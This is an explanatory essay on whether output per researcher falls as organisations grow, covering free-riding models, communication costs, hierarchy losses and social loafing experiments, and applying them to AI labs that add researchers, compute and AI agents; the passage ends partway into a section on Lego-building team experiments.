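# Do large organisations get less from each researcher than small teams, and does it limit AI labs as they grow?

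## The question and the quantities behind it

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that build advanced AI systems. They employ researchers to find better ways of designing and training their models. When a lab doubles its research staff, its managers expect faster progress, but how much faster is hard to predict. Twice as many people might find improvements at twice the old rate, or at one and a half times that rate, or they might get in each other's way so badly that the lab gains almost nothing.

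Many people believe that a researcher in a large organisation achieves less than the same researcher would in a small team. Economists call it a diseconomy of scale when output per unit of input falls as an organisation grows. If such losses are large in AI research, a lab cannot speed up its work simply by hiring. The same may be true of adding AI systems that do research, which labs can add far more quickly than they can recruit people.

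A manufacturer who doubles workers, machines and land can always build a second factory like the first and make twice as many goods. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice as much progress. Two groups that do the same research make the same discovery twice, and a second copy of an algorithm is nearly worthless because everyone could already use the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and later combine the results.

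### Average and marginal output

Output per researcher is an average, calculated by dividing total research results by the number of researchers. A manager deciding whether to hire instead needs to know how much the total would change if one more person joined. Economists call that person the marginal researcher, whose contribution can be far below the average.

Suppose ten researchers find 20 useful improvements a year, or two each. The lab hires ten more people and the total rises to 30, so the newcomers have added one each. Output per researcher has fallen by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, but the lab now moves faster because total output has risen by half. The hiring pays off if one improvement is worth more than the cost of employing a researcher for a year. Total output falls only if an additional researcher's net contribution is negative, for instance because colleagues lose more output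 helping a newcomer than the newcomer produces.

What newcomers add to the total can also differ from what they personally produce. In the example, each newcomer might find 1.5 improvements while the old staff, who now spend more time in meetings, drop from two each to 1.5. Alternatively, the old staff might still find two each and the newcomers only one. Both cases give a total of 30 and an average of 1.5, so these figures alone don't show whether growth has slowed everybody down or the lab has hired weaker people.

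Real labs are harder to measure than this, partly because improvements differ in size and there is no settled way to count researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's staff use AI in their own work, uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Under that definition, output per researcher could fall at a lab that hires many support engineers, even if its scientists had become more productive.

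### Teams, organisations and fields

"Size" can refer to the team, the organisation or the field, and people often switch between these meanings when they argue about scale. A team is a group of people who work on one problem and depend on each other's results from week to week. An organisation is an employer with many teams under one management and one budget. The field is everyone who works on the subject, across all companies and universities.

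Organisation size, team size and field size can each change while the others stay the same. For example, a field might consist of ten labs, each with 100 researchers in teams of five. If the ten labs merge into two labs of 500, the typical organisation becomes five times as large, but the teams and the field stay the same size. If the labs instead regroup their staff into teams of 20, only team size changes. If ten more labs of the same kind open, the field doubles in size, but the labs and teams do not grow.

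The distinction matters because the losses plausibly arise at different levels. Layers of approval come from the organisation. Whether people feel their own effort makes a difference probably depends more on the team, and on how the employer shares out rewards. Duplicated work can occur anywhere, but competing labs are especially prone to it because they keep their methods secret. When the evaluation group METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers elsewhere will presumably have to rediscover some of that information. By reducing this duplication, a merger of two labs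 could raise output per researcher even though it creates a larger organisation.

Evidence from one level therefore transfers poorly to another. A manager can learn little about a company of 5,000 people who work in threes from an experiment in which groups of eight do worse per person than groups of three. Likewise, a field can get less from each researcher over the decades even if none of its large employers is badly run.

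### Effective research effort

Economists often summarise the effect of numbers in one formula:

effective research effort = L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent. Doubling the staff doubles the effort if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0. Values in between mean that effort grows more slowly than headcount, and a value above 1 would mean that researchers make each other more productive.

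If λ is 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the number of researchers multiplies effort by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Assuming output is proportional to effort, the lab's total output rises by 62%, while average output per researcher falls by 19%, because 1.62 ÷ 2 is 0.81. Under the formula, these percentages are the same whether the lab grows from 50 people to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

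The next researcher adds even less than the current average. With L researchers, total effort is L^λ, so average effort per head is L^(λ−1). The derivative of total effort, λ × L^(λ−1), approximates what one more person adds, which is λ times the average. With λ = 0.7 and 100 researchers, total effort equals that of about 25 people working without any losses, so the average is about 0.25 and the next person adds about 0.18.

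| λ | Effort after doubling staff | Output per head after doubling staff | Staff needed to double effort | Effort with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.00 of former level | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 0.81 | 2.7 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 0.66 | 5.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 0.57 | 32 times | 1.6 times |

Forecasters disagree about which row is closest to the truth for AI research. One way to check a proposed value of λ is to apply the formula from the first researcher upwards. With λ = 0.4, a lab of 1,000 people would achieve only as much as one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which is hard to believe. With λ = 0.7, it would be 126 times normal speed. A value that fits one doubling of an existing lab may still give absurd results when applied to a thousandfold increase in size.

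Extending the formula in the other direction, to enormous numbers of researchers, is also risky. Trammell objects that economists' standard models allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. His counterexample is a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. So at some headcount, doubling the number of researchers again speeds up progress much less than the formula predicts.

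The sequence of steps in the factory is also the reason to separate the number of researchers from their serial speed, meaning how fast one researcher, or one chain of dependent steps, moves through the work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies considered a hypothetical lab where 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times faster than a human, giving 900 times the original mental labour. Applying λ = 0.7 to the whole 900 raises effort 117-fold. Applying it only to the 30 copies, and counting the extra speed in full, raises effort 324-fold. The second calculation is more natural for thinking, because thinking faster requires no coordination with anyone, but it does not make an experiment finish sooner.

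The exponent describes a result and does not identify its cause. At least four causes could push it below 1:

- Motivation may weaken, because each person receives a smaller share of the reward for their own effort.
- Coordination has a cost, in the time and errors that go into dividing work, communicating about it and recombining it.
- Several researchers may find the same thing, so that the lab pays for one discovery more than once.
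- Later hires may be less able, if a lab recruits the best candidates first.

The causes call for different remedies, and they may not apply to AI systems as they do to people. Identical copies of an AI system do not get less able as their number grows, and Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than humans, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessors recorded. He also warns that copies of one system share the same biases, which could make them more likely to duplicate each other's work. An exponent estimated from human laboratories may therefore not hold for a lab full of AI researchers, even if it is accurate for human ones.

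Early researchers in any area tend to pick the easy improvements, so a lab that grows over five years may get less from each person simply because the remaining problems are harder. The same would happen in a lab of constant size. Isolating λ requires comparing larger and smaller groups that start from the same state of knowledge, and historical records seldom allow this.

### What AI researchers do, and why they need compute

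A typical AI research project starts with an idea, such as a change to the training procedure that might help a model learn more from the same data. The researcher codes the change, trains one small model with it and one without, and compares the two. If the gain looks real, colleagues repeat the test at larger scale and eventually build the change into the company's next main model.

Labs commonly divide this work between two jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes research scientists as the people who propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs, gather data and monitor experiments to prevent crashes. The two roles overlap a good deal. The eight researchers and engineers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also listed communication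 and studying other people's work among their tasks, and both would plausibly take longer in a bigger lab. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on a catalogue of American occupations, splits AI R&D into more than sixty tasks.

These tasks depend on each other, so hiring more people for only one of them has limited benefit. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the entire process. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's success. If a lab doubles its programmers but doesn't change its planning, it may produce twice as much code without producing more good ideas.

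AI research also depends on computing power, because experiments run on large numbers of specialised chips. A lab's experiment compute is the computing power it sets aside for testing ideas, rather than for training or serving its final models. Suppose 100 researchers share 10,000 chips, or 100 chips each. If the lab doubles its staff and buys no more chips, each researcher has 50 and must run smaller experiments or wait longer for results. Output per researcher then falls, even if everyone is as motivated, well organised and able as before. Any claim about what extra staff achieve should therefore state whether experiment compute grew too.

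People inside the labs regard compute as scarce. Forethought asked five interviewees about a lab with 900 times the mental labour, and the main conclusion was that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold it back. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

These are judgements, but an episode in August 2026 gives them some support. OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the chips allocated to one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments to run. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but many computations within a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, so shortening a single experiment takes faster chips or better methods.

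Figures per head are easy to misread when several inputs change at once. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but this doesn't show that growth had no downside for the company, because its compute also grew significantly over the same period and its researchers came to rely on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

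In a later OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents need to raise productivity less to make up for that loss when λ is lower, because each marginal colleague adds less. If λ is 1, a team that loses 40% of its people loses 40% of its effort, and the agents must make the remaining people 67% more productive to compensate. If λ is 0.7, the team loses only 30% of its effort, and a gain of 43% is enough.

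## Why output per person could fall or rise as an organisation grows

Economists have built separate models of the factors that could push the parallelisation exponent above or below 1. In some, a hundred people achieve no more than one person would. In others, output per person barely falls as an organisation grows, and in a few it rises.

### Free riding

In a simple model, n people share the proceeds of their work equally. Each person chooses an effort level e, which adds e to the team's output and reduces that person's well-being by e²/2 through tiredness and lost leisure. This loss rises faster than the effort because the tenth hour of work in a day is harder than the first.

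Someone who works alone keeps everything they produce, so their gain from effort e is e − e²/2, which is largest at e = 1. In a team of n, each person keeps only 1/n of what their effort adds, so their gain is e/n − e²/2, which is largest at e = 1/n. In a team of ten, each person therefore puts in a tenth of the effort that would be best for the group. Total output is n × 1/n = 1 whatever the size of the team, so λ is 0.

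Free riding leaves all ten worse off. If everyone worked at full effort, each would receive 1, less 0.5 for the effort, for a net gain of 0.5. When they free ride, each nets only 0.095. Nobody can fix this by working harder on their own, because nine-tenths of the extra output would go to colleagues.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that if pay can depend only on a team's total output, no rule that pays out exactly what the team earns will make full effort everyone's best choice. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the theorem, explains why. When output falls short, nobody knows who slacked off, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of ten at full effort, a person who does 0.1 less work saves about 0.1 in effort costs. Deterring this means cutting each member's pay by about 0.1, or 1 in total, but output,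 and so total pay, has fallen by only 0.1.

Holmstrom's remedy is an owner who does none of the work and keeps the money if the team misses its target. The owner could promise each of the ten people 0.6 only if output reaches 10. Each person needs 0.5 to make up for full effort, so they gain 0.1 by working hard and lose the whole payment by slacking off. Holmstrom concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour would have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the members.

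However, the scheme can fail if people expect their colleagues to slack off, because one person can't reach the target alone and so has no reason to work. The owner must also know what full effort would produce, which is hard to know in research. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the scheme does not generally work when team members dislike risk.

### Monitoring, peer pressure and repeated dealings

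All of this assumes that nobody can reward individual effort. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms deal with free riding by having one person specialise in monitoring the others. The monitor keeps whatever is left after paying wages, so they have good reason to watch carefully. If the monitor can pay each person for their own work, free riding disappears at any team size. Monitoring is probably harder in research than in a factory, because a manager can count a researcher's experiments but may not know whether one failed because of carelessness, a poor idea or bad luck.

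Colleagues often know more about each other's effort than their manager does. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, accepted that free riding would seem to stop profit sharing from motivating people in an organisation of any significant size. They then analysed how shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring could restore that motivation. But peer pressure is also subject to free riding, because someone who confronts a lazy colleague bears all the awkwardness and receives only 1/n of the benefit when n people share the profits equally. Peer pressure therefore seems most likely to work in small groups whose members see each other daily, though a company of thousands can contain many such groups.

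People who expect to keep working together also have more to lose by slacking off. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), which uses professional cycling as an example, notes that teams that expect to stay together can sustain efficient effort through bonuses that members honour without court enforcement.

In the worked example, suppose everyone gives full effort until output falls short, then cuts their effort to 1/n for good. No one then has a reason to slack off if they value each period's payoff at least half as much as the previous period's, whatever the size of the group. Other models are less favourable to large groups. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) cite work by Bendor and Mookherjee in which cooperation breaks down beyond a critical group size. It is also hard to believe that thousands of people would stop working because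 one of them slacked off for a month, especially if bad luck could explain the shortfall.

Cycling teams face a further problem because riders know more than their managers about their own form on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had supported a leader who was unwell when Cavendish himself was strong. A lab that gives engineers and chips to the wrong project similarly loses output, even if everyone works hard.

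### Why small teams can write sharper contracts

Rasmusen and Zenger argue that a suitable contract can sometimes prevent shirking in a firm of any size, so people in larger firms don't necessarily shirk more just because each of them influences output less. They examine what such a contract costs when luck affects the results.

In one model, an employer sees only the team's total output and punishes everyone if it falls below a threshold. One shirker lowers the expected total by the same amount in a team of any size, but the total varies more by chance in a larger team, so shirking is harder to distinguish from bad luck. To keep the same chance of catching a shirker as the team grows, the employer has to set a threshold that hard-working teams will miss more often.

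Suppose, for example, that each person's luck is independent and that shirking lowers a person's expected output by twice the standard deviation of one person's luck. The employer sets the threshold so that a team with one shirker misses it half the time. If everyone works hard, a team of four still misses it 16% of the time, a team of 25 misses it 34% of the time, and a team of 100 misses it 42% of the time. The largest team is therefore punished almost as often when everyone works hard as when one person shirks. People would demand higher pay to accept such a contract, or would work elsewhere.

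The same reasoning applies if people differ in ability rather than effort. A small team can deter weak applicants by offering a contract that rewards good results. Able people like such a contract because it ensures that their colleagues are good. A large team would have to pay more to attract them with a similar contract. Rasmusen and Zenger expect many large employers to offer fixed wages instead, and to rely on tests, monitoring and easily observed qualities such as length of service.

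Rasmusen and Zenger argue that a large company cannot easily copy its small rivals by paying each team for its own results, because a team's output usually depends on other teams and on management. In an AI lab, a team that designs training methods may miss its goal because another team supplied poor data or because managers moved its chips elsewhere. Small firms should therefore have the least advantage where a large company can give its teams separate tasks with results that anyone can measure.

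### The cost of communication

Even fully motivated people have to spend time keeping each other informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Software engineers have a related rule of thumb, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later.

If every pair of researchers in a team of n must stay in touch, and each link takes 1% of both people's time, then each person has a fraction 1 − 0.01(n − 1) of their time left for research. Total output is n times that fraction.

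| Staff | Pairs | Time left for research | Total output, in full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 76% | 19.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 26% | 19.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1% | 1.0 |

Output peaks at about 50 people, who produce as much as 25 people spending all their time on research. Each additional researcher then reduces total output, because colleagues lose more research time to the newcomer than the newcomer contributes. The peak depends heavily on how much time each link takes. If a link takes 0.1% of a person's time, output peaks at about 500 people, who produce as much as 250 people spending all their time on research.

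A well-managed lab of 100 would limit who talks to whom. If it splits into ten teams of ten, in which everyone talks to their own teammates but only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. Ordinary members then spend 9% of their time on communication and leaders spend 18%, so total output rises from the equivalent of 1 full-time researcher to about 90.

A lab of 1,000 could add another level by grouping its hundred teams into ten divisions. Team leaders would talk to the other leaders in their division, and the ten division heads would talk to each other. The lab would need 4,995 links and produce about 900 full-time equivalents, so output per head would be almost the same as in the lab of 100.

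Dividing researchers into teams reduces the need for communication only if the work is modular, meaning that people in different teams can do their jobs without knowing much about each other's. Somebody has to decide how to divide the tasks, and in research that division can turn out to be wrong. For instance, one team might improve the training data while another improves the training procedure, and the lab might then find that the two improvements don't work together. The teams would then need to have the discussions they had skipped and repeat some experiments.

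### What hierarchy does to information

Leaders who speak for their teams also pass on an imperfect version of what their teams know. The economist Oliver Williamson built a model of firm size on this idea in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument, including an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

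In Williamson's model, each subordinate carries out only a fraction of what their superior intends, and the losses compound from level to level. If every manager has ten subordinates, 1,000 workers are three steps below the top. If each step preserves 90% of what was intended, about 73% of the workers' output (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) serves the aims of the person in charge.

Williamson's assumptions also imply a value for the parallelisation exponent. If each manager has s subordinates, N workers are log N ÷ log s steps from the top, and their useful output is N multiplied by a once for every step. This simplifies to N^λ, where

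λ = 1 + log a ÷ log s

If each manager has ten subordinates and each step preserves 90% of what the superior wanted, the exponent λ is about 0.95. That implies a much milder loss than the 0.7 or 0.4 that some forecasters have in mind for AI research. Distortion alone would produce an exponent of 0.7 only if each step lost half of what the superior wanted.

Even a small loss at each level eventually limits the size of a profitable firm, because each new level multiplies the wage bill by about s but output by only a × s. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002) reports that Williamson applied the model to data from 500 of the largest American firms and found that the best number of levels was between four and seven. A firm can avoid adding levels by giving each manager more subordinates, but managers then have less time for each person, which lowers a.

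Economists disagree about whether the losses accumulate like this. Marris and Mueller built a model in which effective monitoring corrects errors, so an organisation could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it because, they argue, a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That seems right for a message that travels only by word of mouth, but a research director can read the original experiment logs instead of relying on what others pass along. The director's attention is harder to expand. Williamson argued that a fully occupied executive can learn about new departments only by knowing less about the old ones.

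### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others finish, however well people communicate. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and his formula applies equally to people. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers can divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/n)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, including 20 days of steps that can't be divided among people. Ten researchers would need 20 days for those steps and 8 for the rest, so they would finish in 28 days, or 3.6 times as fast. A hundred researchers would need 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times as fast. The project always takes at least 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. Trammell's robot factory has the same kind of hard ceiling, which the formula L^λ lacks.

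Amdahl's law limits the speed of one project rather than the output of a whole lab. A hundred researchers could run ten such projects at once, with ten people on each, and finish them all in 28 days. The limit applies to the whole lab only to the extent that later projects need the results of earlier ones.

### What large organisations do better

Canbäck cites a standard list of reasons why unit costs fall with size: inputs that a firm can't buy in fractions, set-up costs, and the division of labour. All of them apply to research. For example, a lab of 500 can employ someone who spends all day diagnosing faulty chips and gets very good at it. In a lab of five, that specialist would be idle most of the time, so the lab needs people who can do a bit of everything.

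Shared tools can matter even more. Suppose ten engineers must maintain the software that schedules experiments, regardless of how many researchers use it. That leaves 20 people (67%) for research in a lab of 30, and 200 (95%) in a lab of 210. If researchers in both labs are equally productive, research output per employee is 43% higher in the larger one. A lab with many chips can also devote most of them to one large experiment for a day, which would be impossible if the chips were split among ten separate labs.

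Knowledge is easier to share than equipment because using it doesn't wear it out. When one team finds a better training method, every other team in the firm can adopt it, and the firm doesn't have to worry about helping a competitor. Failed experiments are useful too, because colleagues who know about them can avoid the same dead ends. But learning what others have tried takes time, so a growing lab must choose how much duplication to tolerate and how much time to spend on coordination.

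A large company also gains more from the same discovery. A method that cuts the cost of running AI models by 1% saves $1 million a year for a company that spends $100 million a year on running them, and $100 million for one that spends $10 billion. Economists have tested this idea, known as cost spreading, on data about firms' research spending.

Output per researcher is hard to compare between companies of different sizes because a larger company can profit from smaller improvements. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, a company that spends $100 million a year should hire another one only if that person can be expected to cut its costs by at least 1%. A company that spends $10 billion breaks even at 0.01%. The larger company should therefore keep hiring long after the smaller one has stopped, and will probably make fewer or smaller discoveries per researcher. Its average is lower because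 it pursues less promising ideas that are still worth funding, which doesn't mean that it uses its researchers badly.

### Why a large firm can't simply imitate small ones

In principle, a large firm could do at least as well as its research groups would as separate start-ups. It could let each group work exactly as an independent start-up would, and step in only where that helps, for example to stop two groups from running the same experiment. Williamson called this policy selective intervention, and argued that if it were possible, a single firm would organise all economic activity (recounted in Foss, 2006, *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*).

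According to *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006), Williamson's answer is that such a policy is hard to commit to. Senior managers can promise to interfere only when there is a net gain, but they still decide when that is. *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) traces problems of this kind to two assumptions about people. The first is that people can't foresee everything, so no contract can list every case in which interference would be justified. The second is that some people pursue their own interests dishonestly, so others can't rely on a promise unless something enforces it.

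An AI lab might buy ten start-ups and guarantee each of them 1,000 chips. If its main model is running late a year later, managers might borrow 500 chips from one of the start-ups. That may well be the best use of the chips that month, but the other nine start-ups would learn that their own chips are not safe either. They might then avoid long projects, exaggerate their needs or spend time trying to win favour with senior managers. The possibility of intervention could therefore do more harm than good, even if each intervention is worthwhile on its own.

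Managers' incentives also weaken. The owner of a small firm who neglects its equipment to raise this year's profit bears the loss later, but a division manager on a profit bonus may have moved on by then. Rasmusen and Zenger describe Williamson's view that managers in this position misuse assets and manipulate the accounts, so the parent firm needs extra monitoring and can't safely offer such strong rewards. Tighter control also changes the behaviour of the people under it in unintended ways.

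Canbäck lists four kinds of loss in Williamson's work on firm size. Employees feel less committed when they can't see how their small contribution matters. Senior managers become insulated from staff and shareholders. Large firms tend to reward position and length of service more than merit. Information becomes distorted as it passes through the hierarchy.

Other economists explain the limits differently. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation. On this view, a firm that makes everything internally has no market prices to value its resources. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, emphasises the right to leave. An independent firm that gets a bad deal can take its equipment and contracts elsewhere, and this threat restrains its trading partners. Researchers who resign from a large lab can't take its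 chips with them.

Williamson identifies losses from working inside a firm, but Rasmusen and Zenger point out that he doesn't explain why they must grow with the firm's size, as an account of diseconomies of scale should. A start-up might lose a fifth of its output on joining a company of 500 and the same fifth on joining one of 5,000. In that case, a lab that doubled its staff would lose nothing further from this source. Firms can also reduce these losses. Canbäck found that large manufacturers organised into separate divisions did better than those organised by function, so large firms seem to benefit from partly imitating small ones.

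### What the data should show

Williamson concedes that transaction costs, the costs of organising an exchange inside a firm or through a market, can explain almost anything if an economist can choose them after the fact. The models are more useful where they make different predictions about the same records.

| Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Free riding | Effort drops when more people share one reward, even if the employer stays the same size, and recovers when others can see who did what |
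| Costly team contracts | Small employers tie pay more closely to results and attract abler people; large ones rely on salary, seniority and monitoring |
| Communication links | Losses follow the number of people who depend on each other, and shrink when a large group splits into modules |
| Distorted information | Losses follow the number of management levels, at a given headcount |
| Sequential work | Extra staff shorten each project less and less, but the lab can still run more projects at once |
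| Shared tools and knowledge | Output per head rises with size, especially where fixed costs are high |
| Cost spreading | Large firms make fewer discoveries per researcher but earn more from each one |
| Failed selective intervention | A small firm's output drops after a takeover, even if its team and equipment stay the same |

Rasmusen and Zenger did an early test of their predictions using a 1979 survey of the American workforce. For someone with two years' service, another year raised pay by 1.84% at a large firm and 1.30% at a small one. They had expected this difference if large firms reward seniority instead of results. Full-time employees who weren't paid by the hour worked 2.4 more hours a week in firms with fewer than 25 people than in firms with at least 1,000.

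Hourly employees also worked longer in the smallest firms, by 0.85 hours. The model doesn't predict this, because an employer who pays by the hour already monitors time. So about a third of the larger gap may have nothing to do with incentive contracts. Hours are also a crude measure of effort, particularly in research, and Zenger later surveyed engineers about their work.

Canbäck tested Williamson's four losses on 784 large American manufacturers in 1998. Low commitment, insulated managers and weak incentives were all associated with poorer performance, more in growth than in profitability. The result for distorted information was inconclusive. Every firm had annual revenue above $500 million, so the results are little guide to what happens when a company grows from 50 people to 500.

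## Experiments with groups of people

Large and small employers differ in so many ways that researchers can seldom tell from their records how size alone affects output. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving groups of different sizes the same task, and either assigning people to groups at random or having the same people work both alone and together. If output per person is then lower in the larger groups, size is the cause.

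### Pulling on a rope

The earliest measurements come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who studied in the 1880s how well people push or pull a load by different methods. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one worker pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three together with 160 kg and eight together with 248 kg. Each member of the group of eight therefore contributed 31 kg, 49% of what one person pulled alone. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the article he published in 1913 and finds that comparing groups with individuals was a secondary interest. Until then, psychologists had relied on a short German summary from 1927.

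No single value of the parallelisation exponent, λ, fits these figures. It is about 0.9 going from one worker to two, and about 0.45 going from three to eight. A much better fit is that a group's shortfall from its combined solo strength grows in proportion to the number of pairs of people in it. The shortfall was 0.14 of one person's pull for groups of two, 0.45 for groups of three and 4.08 for groups of eight, which is a ratio of roughly 1 : 3 : 29. Those groups contain 1, 3 and 28 pairs.

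The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed this match and blamed poor coordination, as if each pair of workers got slightly in each other's way. Ringelmann had also attributed the loss mainly to poor coordination, though he knew motivation might play a part. The rule is the same as in the earlier example of a team where everybody talks to everybody, but with a loss of 7% per link instead of 1%. Taken literally, it implies that a group pulls hardest with eight people and that sixteen could not pull at all, so it can't hold far beyond the sizes Ringelmann tested.

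In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues repeated the test with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. They built a wooden frame with footrests to stop people slipping, kept the rope taut and recorded the force electronically. Pairs pulled at 91% of their combined solo strength, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. Most of the decline came with the second and third person, and the differences between groups of three, four, five and six were not statistically significant.

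A manager deciding whether to add people would draw different conclusions from the two studies. As groups in the American study grew from three to six people, each newcomer added 74% of what one person pulled alone, whereas each newcomer added only 28% as Ringelmann's groups grew from three to eight. Ingham and his co-authors suspected that slipping feet, awkward angles and a lack of clear commands explained some of Ringelmann's losses. If so, better equipment and clearer instructions could prevent some of the loss that seems unavoidable as groups grow.

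### Separating lost effort from lost coordination

To find out why the students still pulled less hard in groups, the same researchers ran a second study with sham groups. A blindfolded student stood at the front of the rope, and up to five assistants stood behind him and pretended to pull, swaying the rope a little and making sounds of exertion. Since only the student was pulling, any drop in force had to come from him making less effort, not from poor coordination.

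The 36 students whose results counted pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was helping, at 85% with two helpers and at 86% with five. None of them suspected the trick. Loss of effort therefore explains most of the 18 percentage points that real groups of three lost, and about 14 of the 22 points that real groups of six lost. These shares are approximate because the two studies used different students and slightly different procedures.

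Latané and colleagues pointed out another weakness. Participants who weren't pulling stood and watched, so a student who pulled alone had the largest audience. The audience might have made him pull harder, which would make him look lazy by comparison when he pulled in a group.

Their own experiments had people make noise instead of pulling a rope, and kept the audience constant. They first asked eight groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as possible, alone and together. Pairs produced 71% of the sum of their members' solo sound pressure, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

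In a second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so nobody could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial, a voice announced who should shout. In some trials the experimenters switched one student's headphones to a different track, so he heard that one or five others would shout with him, while everyone else heard that he would shout alone.

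| Group size | Rope, Ringelmann | Rope, real groups (1974) | Rope, sham groups (1974) | Shouting, real groups (1979) | Shouting, sham groups (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% | 85% | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78% | 86% | 36% | 74% |
| 8 | 49% | – | – | – | – |

The percentages show output per person compared with working alone. Shouters in real groups of six lost 64 percentage points. Of these, 26 came from reduced effort, which the experimenters named social loafing. The other 38 came from poor coordination, because people shouted in different directions and at slightly different moments, and some of the sound waves cancelled out. Across all group sizes, Latané and his co-authors attribute about half the loss to each cause. The coordination loss is largely acoustic, so it is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

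The half of the loss that came from reduced effort is easier to apply to research organisations. In the sham groups, effort per person fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.14, where n is the number of people the shouter believed were taking part. With no other losses, total effort would grow as n^0.86, giving a λ of 0.86. The simple free-riding model predicts that each member of a group of six would put in 17% of full effort. The students put in 74%, even though nobody could tell how loudly each one was shouting.

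Even this figure may be too pessimistic, because the same students shouted both alone and in groups. The experimenters acknowledged that it would have made sense for students to save their strength for the solo trials, where the sound meter measured each person separately. People who always work in a team don't have this reason to hold back.

### When people don't loaf

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams collected 78 studies of this kind for their 1993 review *Social Loafing*. On average, working in a group lowered individual effort by 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person working alone put in more effort than about two-thirds of the people working in groups. The effect appeared in both mental and physical tasks, though most of the studies used short laboratory tasks.

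Loafing varied a lot around the average. It shrank or disappeared when others could identify and judge each person's contribution, when the task meant something to the participants, and when they worked with friends or established teammates instead of strangers. People also kept up their effort when they believed that nobody else in the group could contribute what they did.

People's effort also depended on what they expected of their colleagues. In the pooled studies, those who expected their colleagues to perform badly did not loaf, perhaps because they thought the group would fail without them. This runs against the suggestion by Latané and his co-authors that people slack off because they expect others to do so and don't want to carry them.

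Researchers in a lab usually have several of the protections against loafing that Karau and Williams found, which the students in the shouting experiments almost entirely lacked. Colleagues can see who wrote a piece of code or ran an experiment, and many researchers care about the result. These protections can weaken as a project grows. If forty people contribute to a training run, it is hard to tell whose idea made the difference, and some of them may reasonably conclude that the run would have gone just as well without them.

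### Building with Lego

Unlike pulling a rope, where everyone does the same thing at the same time, most work consists of different parts that people must divide up and then fit together. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) imitated this kind of work in *The team scaling fallacy* by having business students build Lego models in randomly assigned teams of two or four.

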